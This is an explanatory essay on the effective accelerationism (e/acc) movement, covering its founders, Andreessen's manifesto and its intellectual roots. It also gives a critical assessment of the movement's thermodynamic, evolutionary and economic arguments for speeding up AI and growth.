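# Effective accelerationism: its case for faster AI and its relation to national interest

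## What is effective accelerationism and who started it?

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement whose adherents believe that technology, above all artificial intelligence, should progress as fast as possible. They oppose most efforts to slow it down. A handful of pseudonymous posters, at least one of them a physicist, started the movement on Twitter in 2022. By the end of 2023, some of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley had added its tag to their profiles. Several backers also say that faster AI is good for America, but their critics, who include security hawks and nationalists, doubt that they are strongly committed to the country.

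Much of what accelerationists want concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Many also favour open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's output. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent open-weight model. In Huxiu's Chinese-language interview *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), the legal scholar Zheng Ge recounts that Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and released its full weights, 2.8 trillion parameters, eleven days later. After such a release, the developer cannot take the model back because other people have copies on their own computers.

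### The founders

In May 2022 the Twitter account Beff Jezos, a pun on the name of Amazon's founder, introduced effective accelerationism (e/acc) as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and invited others to join. Several users asked what e/acc was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the people behind it bonkers. Jezos later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost".

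The founders gave their own account in March 2023, in a live audio discussion on Twitter whose transcript circulates as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. Jezos and a second pseudonymous poster, bayeslord, had met in such audio rooms, often at three or four in the morning and usually with five or ten people listening. They talked about the meaning of life and where civilisation was heading, and they bonded over mocking people who worried about AI. Over a month or two they wrote down beliefs that, according to bayeslord, many people in technology already held but had no word for. Jezos credited the name to "Zesty", presumably @zestular, one of the four handles behind the movement's first newsletter, along with Jezos, bayeslord and @creatine_cycle. Bayeslord said they kept the principles short because they were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals. The vague doctrine turned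 out to give critics less to attack, but it also left outsiders with very little text against which to check what a follower believes.

The name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how their money and careers can do the most good. Many effective altruists came to see human extinction caused by AI as one of the world's most pressing problems, and they funded much of the early research on preventing it. The e/acc founders disagreed with them about both caution and money. Mother Jones quotes Jezos calling charity a waste, because a gift does not grow by itself as a company does, and advising people to invest in startups instead. Bayeslord was alarmed for a more political reason. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, discusses the possibility that some future invention will wreck civilisation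 unless governments can police everyone. Bostrom's argument was conditional, but bayeslord paraphrased it as recommending a global panopticon and a world government. By early 2022, bayeslord thought rich effective altruists such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, were gaining the power to push politics that way.

Jezos stayed anonymous until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. Forbes relied in part on a voice comparison by forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver, and argued that naming him was in the public interest. Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, describes Verdon as a former quantum computing engineer at Google and the founder of Extropic, then a secretive startup designing hardware for AI. A conference biography, Deep Tech Week's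 *Beff Jezos*, also lists a doctorate in applied quantum physics and work on TensorFlow Quantum, Google's software for combining quantum computing with machine learning. Verdon then began giving interviews under his own name after Forbes identified him.

It is unclear who wrote the first e/acc text. The fullest early statement of the doctrine, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared on Jezos's Substack newsletter in July 2022. It refers readers to "the original post by Swarthy", which suggests that Swarthy was someone else. But in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, a rough machine transcript of an interview, Verdon says that the first post went up on "my original substack". Swarthy may have been an earlier pen name of Verdon's, or Verdon may have hosted a friend's essay. Verdon also says that he wrote the follow-up post on principles at about the time he was founding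 his company, Extropic. The doctrine therefore developed alongside a business that stood to gain from demand for AI hardware. That is one reason to consider Verdon's philosophy separately from Extropic's conduct, though it does not prove the doctrine insincere, and he says he had been thinking about the ideas for most of his life.

### Andreessen and the manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), took part in the March 2023 discussion as "pmarca". He told the founders he was not sure he counted as a full effective accelerationist and asked them to judge. He said most accelerationists on the left or right want to speed things up to break them, but he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist", someone who wants more technology and growth because he thinks people need them, and who blames much of the bitterness in politics on fifty years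 of stagnation. Jezos answered "Nailed it", agreeing that this was e/acc.

That same month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months. Over a thousand people signed it at the start, many of them AI technologists. The New Atlantis traces much of e/acc's wider appeal to this moment. Plenty of people who had nothing to do with AI disliked seeing their own industry apologise for itself, and the e/acc tag gave them a quick way to say so. In September The Irish Times (2023) reported that Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, both had the tag on their profiles.

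Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a statement of his own beliefs, on 16 October 2023. He argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that markets are the best way to direct it. He endorses accelerationism by name and defines it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He writes that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He lists enemies, all of them ideas or institutions, including the precautionary principle, "tech ethics", "sustainability" and "existential risk". The essay ends with a list of "patron saints" that begins with the handles of Jezos and bayeslord. However, the text does not use the label "e/acc", and Andreessen calls his position techno-optimism.

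Much of the press was scathing. Fortune (2023) found it amusing that a Silicon Valley investor should attack an unelected and unaccountable elite for playing God with other people's lives. 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, is slightly stronger than the original, which referred to "deceleration" rather than regulation, though that would presumably include regulation that slows AI. Mollman quotes the columnist Ezra Klein, who argued that same month that contempt for most of society will turn people against growth. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White dismissed both effective altruism and effective accelerationism as a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's old impulses. White also notes that the phrase "effective accelerationism" entered the mainstream through the fight inside OpenAI in November 2023, when the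 board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back.

The label spread anyway, and Andreessen's fame soon overshadowed the founders'. Smith (2023), in *Can Marc Andreessen’s e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, found European founders replacing their cartoon-ape pictures with "e/acc" and wrote that Andreessen had inspired the subculture, although Jezos had announced it well over a year before Andreessen's manifesto. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also treats Andreessen's views as the movement's. It lists four main arguments of effective accelerationism, all almost word for word from his manifesto: that everything good comes from growth, that free markets organise a technological society best, that human wants are infinite, and that intelligence and energy should feed each other without limit. The movement's founders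 agree with much of this, but they start from a claim about thermodynamics and evolution that Andreessen does not make.

### Nick Land and the other accelerationisms

The word "accelerationism" is older than e/acc. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land began to describe technology and markets as a single self-reinforcing process, techno-capital, which remakes society whether or not anyone wants it to. The e/acc founders adopted his vocabulary. Jezos talks of the "techno-capital machine", and in the *Notes* the founders look forward to a "technocapital singularity". They also adopted the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, which they credit to Land in a footnote. Land is convinced that no central authority can steer the process, and the founders are similarly hostile to planning. They also share some of his indifference to whether future minds are human, declaring "no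 particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

The e/acc founders dropped Land's pessimism. In Land's account, techno-capital does not run for anybody's benefit and eventually discards human beings. QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026), a repost of an essay by Vincent Lê, who has written a book on Land, contrasts this view with that of terrorists and "tech bros", who both treat accelerationism as a weapon they can use. The founders keep Land's idea of a techno-capital machine but welcome it, because they expect it to enlarge civilisation and carry consciousness to the stars. Jezos describes e/acc as a cure for despair, meant for clever friends who had read too much about AI killing everyone. Andreessen departs further from Land. He borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine", with credit, but insists that the machine "works for us". The founding notes also leave out the attack on democracy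 that runs through Land's later, neoreactionary writing.

Left accelerationists drew the opposite political lesson. In a 2013 manifesto, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued that capitalism holds technology back, and that the left should take over automation and modern logistics and use them for an economy beyond capitalism, with a good deal of planning. For e/acc, the market is what makes technology advance, so it does not seek to replace it. Some critics introduce e/acc with the older formula that the way out of capitalism's problems is through them, which is misleading because its founders are not looking for a way out. Left accelerationism has faded, and Benjamin Noys, an early critic of it, wonders in e-flux (2025) whether it has disappeared or mutated. E/acc's founders knew of left accelerationism, and bayeslord mentioned that the word was "a little controversial" on the left for that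 reason.

E/acc, whose aim is growth, is distinct from violent far-right accelerationism. Violent far-right accelerationists are neo-Nazis who hope to hasten the collapse of society, through terrorism if necessary, so that a white state can replace it. They remain active, and GNET's *From Active Clubs to ‘Acceleration Clubs’* (2026) describes how some of them are adapting the model of the Active Clubs, far-right groups that recruit through fitness and combat sports. The title of Munger's *Accelerationism is Terrorism* (2023), posted the day after Andreessen's manifesto, blurs the difference between the two movements. The post itself criticizes Silicon Valley, and Munger worries that change now outruns what a community can absorb. That worry deserves an answer, but the title is misleading about e/acc, whose founding notes contain no call to violence. Andreessen's manifesto does have one violent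 line, which describes technology as an "assault on the forces of the unknown", but it is a metaphor adapted from the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who later supported Mussolini and whom the manifesto lists among its patron saints.

### Who counts as an accelerationist

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) has no formal organisation or membership list, and Studio Dirt notes that it calls itself a leaderless movement. People usually show that they belong by adding "e/acc" to their profiles, which anyone can do for any reason, perhaps as a joke or to please an investor, and can undo at any time. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* describes looking for reasons not to adopt the label and finding none. It presents e/acc as a revival of the concerns of the extropians, a libertarian circle of the 1990s that hoped technology would overcome human limits. AI was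 only one of those concerns.

No survey or network study appears to have measured how many people use it. The nearest thing to a number is the 67,100 followers that Studio Dirt reported for the Jezos account around the time Forbes named Verdon, and that figure measures attention, since critics and journalists follow such accounts too. The New Atlantis mentions one informal Twitter poll in which self-described effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. The respondents chose themselves, so the poll cannot support much. Statements about what "the movement" thinks of America, or of anything else, therefore rest on what particular people have written and done, and those people fall into four rather different groups:

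- The founders are Verdon, bayeslord and the others behind the posts of 2022. Their writings are the doctrine, as far as there is one.
- Ordinary users of the label have shown sympathy with the movement. It would be rash to assume that they have read the notes on thermodynamics, let alone accepted them.
- Investors such as Andreessen and Tan have endorsed the movement in public. They also have money at stake; a16z, Mother Jones points out, has invested in dozens of AI companies.
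- Some officials and companies favour policies that e/acc also favours, such as light regulation or open-weight models, without using its name. They may have reached those policies by way of commercial interest, party politics or a theory of competition with China.

Founders of e/acc, people who use the label and investors who endorse it can all reasonably be called accelerationists, but an official who merely opposes an AI bill cannot. People can belong to more than one of these groups. The New Atlantis names Jim O'Neill, an investor and former government official, among those whose attention e/acc had caught, but that is weak evidence of what he believes.

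In 2026 the label still appears, though more in outsiders' writing than as a name people use for themselves. On 1 January a16z reposted the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto, and promoted it as techno-optimism. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, from February, treats e/acc as a current influence on how companies develop AI. The August Huxiu interview lists "effective accelerationism" as a keyword, and in it Zheng argues that accelerationists, neoreactionaries and effective altruists all regard democratic deliberation as friction that technology has to get around. Without a count of the profiles that carry the label, nobody can say whether its use has fallen since 2023, or by how much.

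## How does the movement derive its goal from physics and evolution?

The founders of e/acc believe that physics gives civilisation a direction and that people should help it along. They made the case in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon has since said he wrote with bayeslord. They call the text "quickly put together" and its steps come out of order, so any numbered version involves some tidying. The argument goes roughly like this:

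1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so as to absorb and dissipate more of it. To dissipate energy is to spread it out as heat, which raises entropy, loosely the number of microscopic arrangements a system could be in. The founders call this process dissipative adaptation and credit the physicist Jeremy England.
2. Life is a case of it. More organisms consume more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, so nature favours replication, and evolution follows.
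3. Intelligence is the same process on a shorter timescale. A creature that notices patterns can find resources within its own lifetime.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms", groups of agents that act as wholes and compete for resources.
5. Capitalism sends resources to the meta-organisms that are most useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
6. Adaptation depends on variance, the spread of differing designs, firms and policies, so competition finds useful things better than central control does.
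7. People should therefore speed the process up.

The argument describes how the world works until its last line, which tells people what to do. The founders also begin with matter that converts free energy into entropy, but when they urge followers to obey the "will of the universe", they describe civilisation as converting free energy into "utility". England's physics is about heat, not utility. A burning forest converts free energy into heat very well, but nobody, including the founders, considers it a model for civilisation.

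*The thermodynamic efficiency of coupled chaotic dissipative structures* (2026) traces the idea to Ludwig Boltzmann, the nineteenth-century physicist who saw life's struggle for existence as a struggle over entropy. It also cites the ecologist Howard Odum, whose maximum power principle holds that selection should favour systems that increase the overall flow of energy. The founders' version is more ambitious because they extend the idea to companies and states and claim a mathematical basis for it.

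### What the physics proves

The mathematics starts from a relation that Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. Imagine filming every particle in a system and then running the film backwards. If the system sits in surroundings at temperature T while some outside force drives it, then

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT)

P(forward) is the probability that the particles follow one particular path. P(reverse) is the probability that they retrace it when the outside force also runs backwards. Q is the heat that the forward path releases into the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the temperature T into energy. A path that releases 10kT of heat is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as its reversal.

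England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, used this kind of reasoning to set a minimum on the heat that a living thing must give off when it copies itself. Averaging over all the microscopic paths, he found that

Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(1/p)

Q is the average heat released as a system goes from one condition to another, say from one bacterium in a broth to two. ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy, in units of k, and p is the probability that the system would return to the first condition in the same length of time. The left-hand side is the total entropy produced. If the chance of going back is one in a million, that total must be at least ln(1,000,000), about 14. *Origins of Life* (2017) states the general rule that the more irreversible a process is, the larger the minimum entropy it has to produce.

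Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, supported England's bound by rederiving it with deterministic motion in place of random jumps, and found a close variant that also works for quantum systems. But the bound only sets a minimum for the heat released, so it doesn't imply that whatever gives off more heat will outcompete the rest. Ruelle says only that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the *potential* to grow faster.

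England's own examples hardly suggest that nature favors dissipation for its own sake. He considered an RNA molecule that copies itself once an hour and has a half-life of four years. He estimated that it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the chemical reaction supplies about 10. DNA is far more durable, so to copy itself at the same pace it would have to release at least 16, which is more than the reaction can provide. Of the two, only RNA, which needs to release less heat, could copy itself that fast. He also estimated roughly that the gut bacterium *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum heat, and he found its efficiency remarkable.

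Dissipative adaptation is a more speculative idea. Energy from outside can push a clump of matter over a barrier that it would rarely cross by chance. If that energy then escapes as heat, it cannot push the matter back. These changes accumulate, so the matter comes to look well fitted to whatever is driving it. Some experimental results are consistent with this. When researchers put forty conducting beads in oil under a strong voltage, the beads tended to settle into branching patterns that dissipated energy faster than a random arrangement. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* reported that the first tests of England's hypothesis appeared to show how order can arise from nothing.

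Verdon makes a stronger claim. In December 2023, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said the equations show that configurations of matter which capture more free energy and dissipate more heat are "exponentially more likely". The Crooks relation does contain an exponential, but it compares a path with its own reversal, while Verdon is comparing two different futures. In England's account, that comparison depends on three quantities: the energy of each final state, how easily the matter can reach it in the time available, and how much work the matter absorbs on the way. Absorbed work decides the outcome only where the other two are about equal for both futures. England calls it a speculative hypothesis that they often are, and wants researchers to test it system by system. He also concedes that matter with a history of absorbing energy may not go on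 absorbing it, as when a loud note shatters a wine glass and the shards no longer ring.

The post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2016) as the paper that the founders relied on. The paper examines two cases, a particle hopping in an oscillating energy landscape and a population with two kinds of replicator, and ends by discussing "a possible analogy" with the way living things adapt. Extending that analogy to corporations takes several more analogies. Even within biology, *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (Baiesi and Maes, 2017) found no general positive correlation between entropy production and the properties that support life. Molecular motors, daily biological clocks and sensory adaptation all work worse, under some conditions, when they dissipate more.

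England encouraged some of the enthusiasm. Scientific American reported his view that life's origin and evolution "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill". Buchanan (2015), in *Dissipate to replicate*, raised the possibility that the idea also applies to economies. He noted that societies have always ended up using more energy as they grow, even while becoming more efficient, and that this fits England's picture "at least crudely". On whether a general law of thermodynamics is responsible, Buchanan writes "Who knows", and the proofs do not settle the question. The sympathetic writer at Turing Church, who is happy to align with the will of the universe, also suspects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics.

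### Fisher's theorem and the case for variance

In their sixth step, the founders move from physics to biology and cite the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their summary, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. Fitness here means the number of offspring a type leaves, and variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the simplest case, where each type breeds true and generations do not overlap, average fitness rises each generation by the variance divided by the mean.

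If two groups of equal size leave 1.0 and 1.2 offspring per member, mean fitness is 1.1. Each group is 0.1 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.01. In the next generation the fitter group makes up 1.2/2.2 of the population, about 54.5 per cent, and the mean rises to about 1.109. The gain of about 0.009 is the variance divided by the original mean, 0.01/1.1. If everyone had a fitness of 1.1, the variance would be zero and selection would not change the mean.

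So far the founders are right. But after twenty generations the fitter group is about 97 per cent of the population, the mean is nearly 1.2, and most of the variance has gone. Selection uses up variance, and something else, such as mutation or invention, has to replace it. The source of the variance also matters. Suppose everyone has a fitness of 1.0, and half of them are swapped for a type with 0.8. The variance is again 0.01, and the mean now climbs by about 0.011 a generation, faster than in the first example. A rule of "more variance" would count the swap as an improvement, but the mean climbs faster only because the swap lowered it to 0.9, and it can never rise above its original 1.0.

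Fisher's theorem also has narrower conditions than the *Notes* suggest. It covers inherited differences whose effects add together. On George Price's reading from the 1970s, which most biologists now follow, it describes only the change that natural selection causes while the environment stays fixed. A population with plenty of variance can still decline if the climate changes or its rivals improve. Verdon defends variance mainly by arguing that the environment keeps changing, a situation the theorem doesn't cover. He also argues that when nobody knows what conditions are coming, it is safer to have several designs than one. That argument is sensible and does not depend on the theorem.

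The arithmetic carries over to firms fairly well. If some firms grow faster than others and keep their methods, the average growth rate will rise as the fast growers take a larger share of the market. Firms also copy one another's good ideas, which can speed up this rise. But fitness here means only growth, so a firm that grows by poisoning a river or bribing an official also counts as fit. The founders' fifth step, that resources go to whatever is useful to civilisation, needs a separate argument about when profit and usefulness coincide.

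The theorem applies poorly to policies. Countries do not produce offspring that inherit their laws with small changes, governments copy each other for reasons that have little to do with results, and a bad policy can survive for decades. Verdon partly concedes this. In a 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he complained that failing governments are much harder to get rid of than failing companies. He added that selection among whole countries would be devastating for the people living in them.

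Hsu objected that people who worry about AI would accept as much variance as they could get, so long as the chance of a catastrophe for humanity stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because the rare breakthroughs also lie in the tails of the distribution. He has a point, since nobody can be sure beforehand which experiments will be the breakthroughs. Still, institutions routinely limit losses without limiting gains. Limited liability, for example, caps what an investor can lose in a company but not what they can gain. Verdon's favourite evidence for variance, the huge returns of San Francisco's startups, comes from a system with that cap. An investor can also lose ninety startups and do well on the next ten, but humanity has only one civilisation to risk.

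The *Notes* contain a better argument against central control that doesn't depend on Fisher or thermodynamics. Planners rely on simple models of a complicated world, information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and anyone who corrupts the few people at the top corrupts the whole system. Economists have made similar arguments for most of a century. How far to decentralise is a matter of degree, though. Verdon said on Hsu's podcast that he used to want pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is right, with central authorities setting a few broad controls, as the Federal Reserve does with interest rates.

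### From "is" to "ought"

Even if all the science were correct, it would not follow that anyone should help the process along. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts do not imply a duty without a premise about what is good. A reader commenting under the *Notes* made the same point with the example of a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil.

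On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people have to obey even if they don't believe in it. The comparison hurts his case, because gravity doesn't make falling good, and people who build lifts and aircraft obey it too. If thermodynamics is like gravity, a civilisation that grows slowly obeys it as fully as one that grows fast.

Critics can misapply the is-ought objection. In a debate with Connor Leahy, who campaigns about the dangers of AI, Verdon said that people like friendship because evolution hard-coded them to. Leahy accused him of mixing "is" and "ought". *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate* rightly defends Verdon on this exchange, because explaining where a preference comes from is different from claiming that people ought to have it.

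The founders' best reply is to admit the missing premise and defend it. Verdon came close when he described e/acc's core thesis to Fridman: thermodynamic adaptation got us here, and "that process is good and we should keep it going". Every ethical theory needs a starting premise, and a utilitarian can't prove from physics that pleasure is good either. So Hume's point does not refute e/acc, but it does rule out the claim that e/acc's morality follows from the equations. The founders therefore have to argue for the premise on its merits. The process that made us also made smallpox, so gratitude to it is an odd reason to accept the premise.

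Verdon also argues for growth as a means of survival. He told Hsu that whatever you care about has to last, and that things that stand still get outcompeted, so the choice is to "accelerate or die". This argument requires only that you want something to survive, which nearly everyone does. But the founders are content for minds on other hardware to carry civilisation forward, so "civilisation" might persist while most of what people wanted to keep disappears. Speed also helps survival only in some situations, such as when a species is racing a parasite, and not in others, such as driving on ice.

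Verdon's most developed answer, given to Manifold, is that capturing free energy is "a much better metric for the progress of civilization" than happiness. He considers pleasure and pain noisy signals of an organism's chances of survival, with pain warning that you may be about to die. People who chase the signal, in his account, end up with slot machines, drugs and TikTok. He regards energy as objective, and had earlier told Fridman that there are few ways to game it. His preferred measure is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much energy as its planet receives from its star, a Type II civilisation uses the star's whole output, and a Type III civilisation uses a galaxy's.

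Verdon's case against happiness as a goal is sound up to a point. Few people would choose a lifetime of drugged contentment, and philosophers have long held this against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. But it would be just as hard to find anyone who chose a life because it used more energy. Energy use is also easy to inflate, since anyone can burn gas in an empty field. Verdon would answer that he counts only the energy that goes into a civilisation's "sustenance and growth", and that he cares how long the civilisation lasts. Somebody then has to decide what counts as sustenance, and what counts as the same civilisation a thousand years later. England described a similar problem with bacteria when he wrote that nothing in the motion of the atoms marks out a cell copying itself until an observer classifies the arrangements. If a physicist needs a microbiologist to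 say what a bacterium is, Verdon needs somebody to say what a civilisation is, so his measure still depends on the human judgement he hoped to remove.

Verdon is now preparing formal papers with colleagues of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory also uses the term "free energy". Friston's free energy is a statistical measure of roughly how badly an organism's expectations fit what it senses. Organisms try to reduce it, whereas they try to gather thermodynamic free energy. Verdon says the two are correlated, but he still has to show how in the papers.

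He still appeals to happiness, though he told Hsu that suffering is "not even an objective thing" in physics. In the same conversation he warned that his opponents' regime would cause a lot of suffering, and he promised longer, better lives to everyone who accelerates. Those are good reasons to want technology, and most people would give them first, but they don't come from thermodynamics.

### Why would an inevitable process need advocates?

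Verdon says that progress is "inevitable" and that nobody has the power to stop it. He also says he created a movement because AI would otherwise have faced too much regulation, and that without it "we would have pretty bad outcomes". It is hard to explain why inevitable progress needs a movement, just as Marxists who thought capitalism was bound to fall had trouble explaining why they needed a party.

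Verdon gives three reasons why advocacy still matters if growth follows from a physical law. First, the law is statistical, so the long-run trend is upwards but fluctuates, and a campaign can shorten a downturn. Second, advocacy affects who takes part. Some people will climb the Kardashev scale whatever happens, and the rest can join them or, in Hsu's phrase, "join the Amish". The third, his favourite, is hyperstition, a word from Nick Land's circle for a belief that helps to make itself true. On this view, persuading people is part of how the process works, because optimists build things while pessimists bring on what they fear.

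All three are coherent, but each weakens the claim that the outcome is inevitable. A trend that holds on average across the universe is little help in predicting what will happen on one planet in one decade. Verdon himself describes a future in which a world government freezes technology and an asteroid then wipes everyone out, which would break no law of physics. He also refuses to put a probability on AI destroying humanity, on the grounds that the world is too chaotic to forecast, yet he maintains that physics makes a "better and grander" future more likely. These positions don't quite contradict each other, because a long-run trend can be predictable when individual events are not, as with climate and weather. But to defend both, he would need the general law that England's hypothesis has not yet supplied.

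Hyperstition, the idea that beliefs can change which future arrives, weakens his argument the most. If it is true, the future is not fixed, and people who want to slow down are as much a product of evolution as people who want to speed up, so physics gives no reason to prefer either side.

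## Why does it treat economic growth as the source of other goods?

Marc Andreessen's case for acceleration rests on economics and doesn't depend on any claims about thermodynamics. People want health, safety, comfort and leisure, and a society that produces more can provide more of them. Andreessen puts this more strongly in his manifesto: "We believe everything good is downstream of growth." Fortune called the essay "a defense of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism", which is fair, though much of the essay's economics is more conventional than its tone.

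Andreessen counts three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. Developed countries have too few births, and resource use has physical and political limits, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. His list leaves out capital, such as machines and buildings, but this weakens his argument only slightly. Each extra tractor adds less to a farm than the one before, so no country can keep growing forever just by adding more of the same equipment. The economist Robert Solow estimated in 1957 that technical change accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. Solow counted as technical change whatever capital and hours could not explain, so his figure also includes better schooling and management.

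Ideas don't have the tractor's limit, because any number of farmers can use the same planting method at once. But finding new ideas takes more and more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the population stops growing, the number of researchers will eventually stop growing too. That is a good reason to want AI that can do research, and Andreessen comes close to making this argument when he calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development.

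Small differences in growth matter a great deal if they last. An economy that grows at 2 per cent a year is 2.7 times its original size after fifty years (1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.69). At 3 per cent it is 4.4 times its original size (1.03⁵⁰ ≈ 4.38), or 63 per cent larger than the slower economy. If a policy raises growth to 3 per cent for only five years before it falls back to 2, the economy is just 5 per cent larger after fifty years than it would have been. American income per head has grown at close to 2 per cent a year for about a century and a half, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. To bring the larger gain, AI would have to raise the growth rate permanently, which those inventions did not do.

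### Markets and the innovator's 2 per cent

Andreessen distrusts planners for much the same reason as the e/acc founders. He credits the economist Friedrich Hayek with the idea that the knowledge that matters is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Markets collect it largely through prices. A shortage pushes a price up, the high price attracts entrepreneurs, and their competition brings it down again.

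This argument is stronger on how people find uses for a technology than on where technology comes from. Andreessen's examples of success include the Internet, which grew out of a network the US Defense Department paid for, and the Green Revolution, in which foundations and governments funded much of the crop breeding. He also says Richard Nixon was right to call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, which was a government plan. He does leave some room for public spending, since he says markets create the wealth that pays for basic research.

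Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus to show that the benefits of technology spread widely. In his 2004 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus studied how much of the gain from innovation goes to innovators as profit beyond the ordinary return on their capital. His model divides the cost savings from innovation between buyers, through lower prices, and innovators, through wider profit margins. Using data on American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators keep about 7 per cent of the gain at first, that competition then reduces this advantage by about 20 per cent a year, and that they keep about 2.2 per cent of an innovation's value over its life.

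In a simplified example, an invention saves $100 a year forever. The innovator keeps $7 of that in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth, for a total of $35, while buyers go on saving. If later years are discounted at 5 per cent a year, the innovator's share of the total savings is only 1.4 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it is 2.3 per cent.

The estimate is an average for a whole economy, though. It includes improvements that no firm could own, including those from public research, so a company with a strong patent may keep far more than 2 per cent. The data also end in 2001, before the rise of today's largest technology companies. And statistics on business output do not subtract pollution or other harm to people outside the sale.

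Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The ratio is about right if innovators keep 2 per cent of the value they create, but they give up the other 98 per cent because rivals force them to. A firm that could keep rivals out would keep more, so the ratio is not inherent. The ratio also does not show who receives the 98 per cent, which could go mostly to the rich or mostly to the poor.

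Nordhaus's estimate also weakens the manifesto's claim that profits give people the incentive to supply what others want. If an inventor collects only about $2 of every $100 of value an invention creates, many inventions worth having will never look profitable. Economists have long used this gap to argue for public funding of research. The estimate therefore gives more support to Andreessen's claim that technology benefits the public than to his claim that free markets are the best way to organise it.

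### Does growth make people better off?

A fair reading of the claim that everything good comes from growth is that growth makes most other good things easier to get. Taken literally, the claim is false, because people had friends, music and children for thousands of years in economies that hardly grew. Andreessen also says that stagnation leads to "zero-sum thinking", the belief that people can gain only at someone else's expense. The economist Benjamin Friedman defended a similar view in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), arguing that societies tend to become more tolerant and democratic when living standards rise. He also discussed an exception, the Great Depression, when Americans responded to economic collapse with the New Deal.

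Surveys of happiness mostly support the fairer reading. In 1974 Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, yet average happiness had not risen as the country grew richer. In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers looked at many more countries and found that people in richer ones were more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that more income stopped mattering above some level. Some of that difference may be due to other things rich countries have, such as better government.

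In their data, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income goes with about the same improvement, whether from $1,000 a year to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. Growth therefore does the most good where people are poor. Andreessen quotes Paul Collier, an economist best known for writing about the poorest countries, as saying that lack of growth is a "kill-all". If a rich country grows at 3 per cent a year instead of 2 for fifty years, its output ends up 63 per cent higher. That is about seven-tenths of a doubling, so the gain in satisfaction is real but less dramatic than the output figure suggests.

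Health depends on knowledge at least as much as on income. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that income growth explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the rise in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the rest came from things like vaccines and insecticides, which helped countries that were still poor. Andreessen could rightly reply that vaccines are technology, but here technology improved health directly rather than through economic growth, and governments and international agencies delivered much of that technology.

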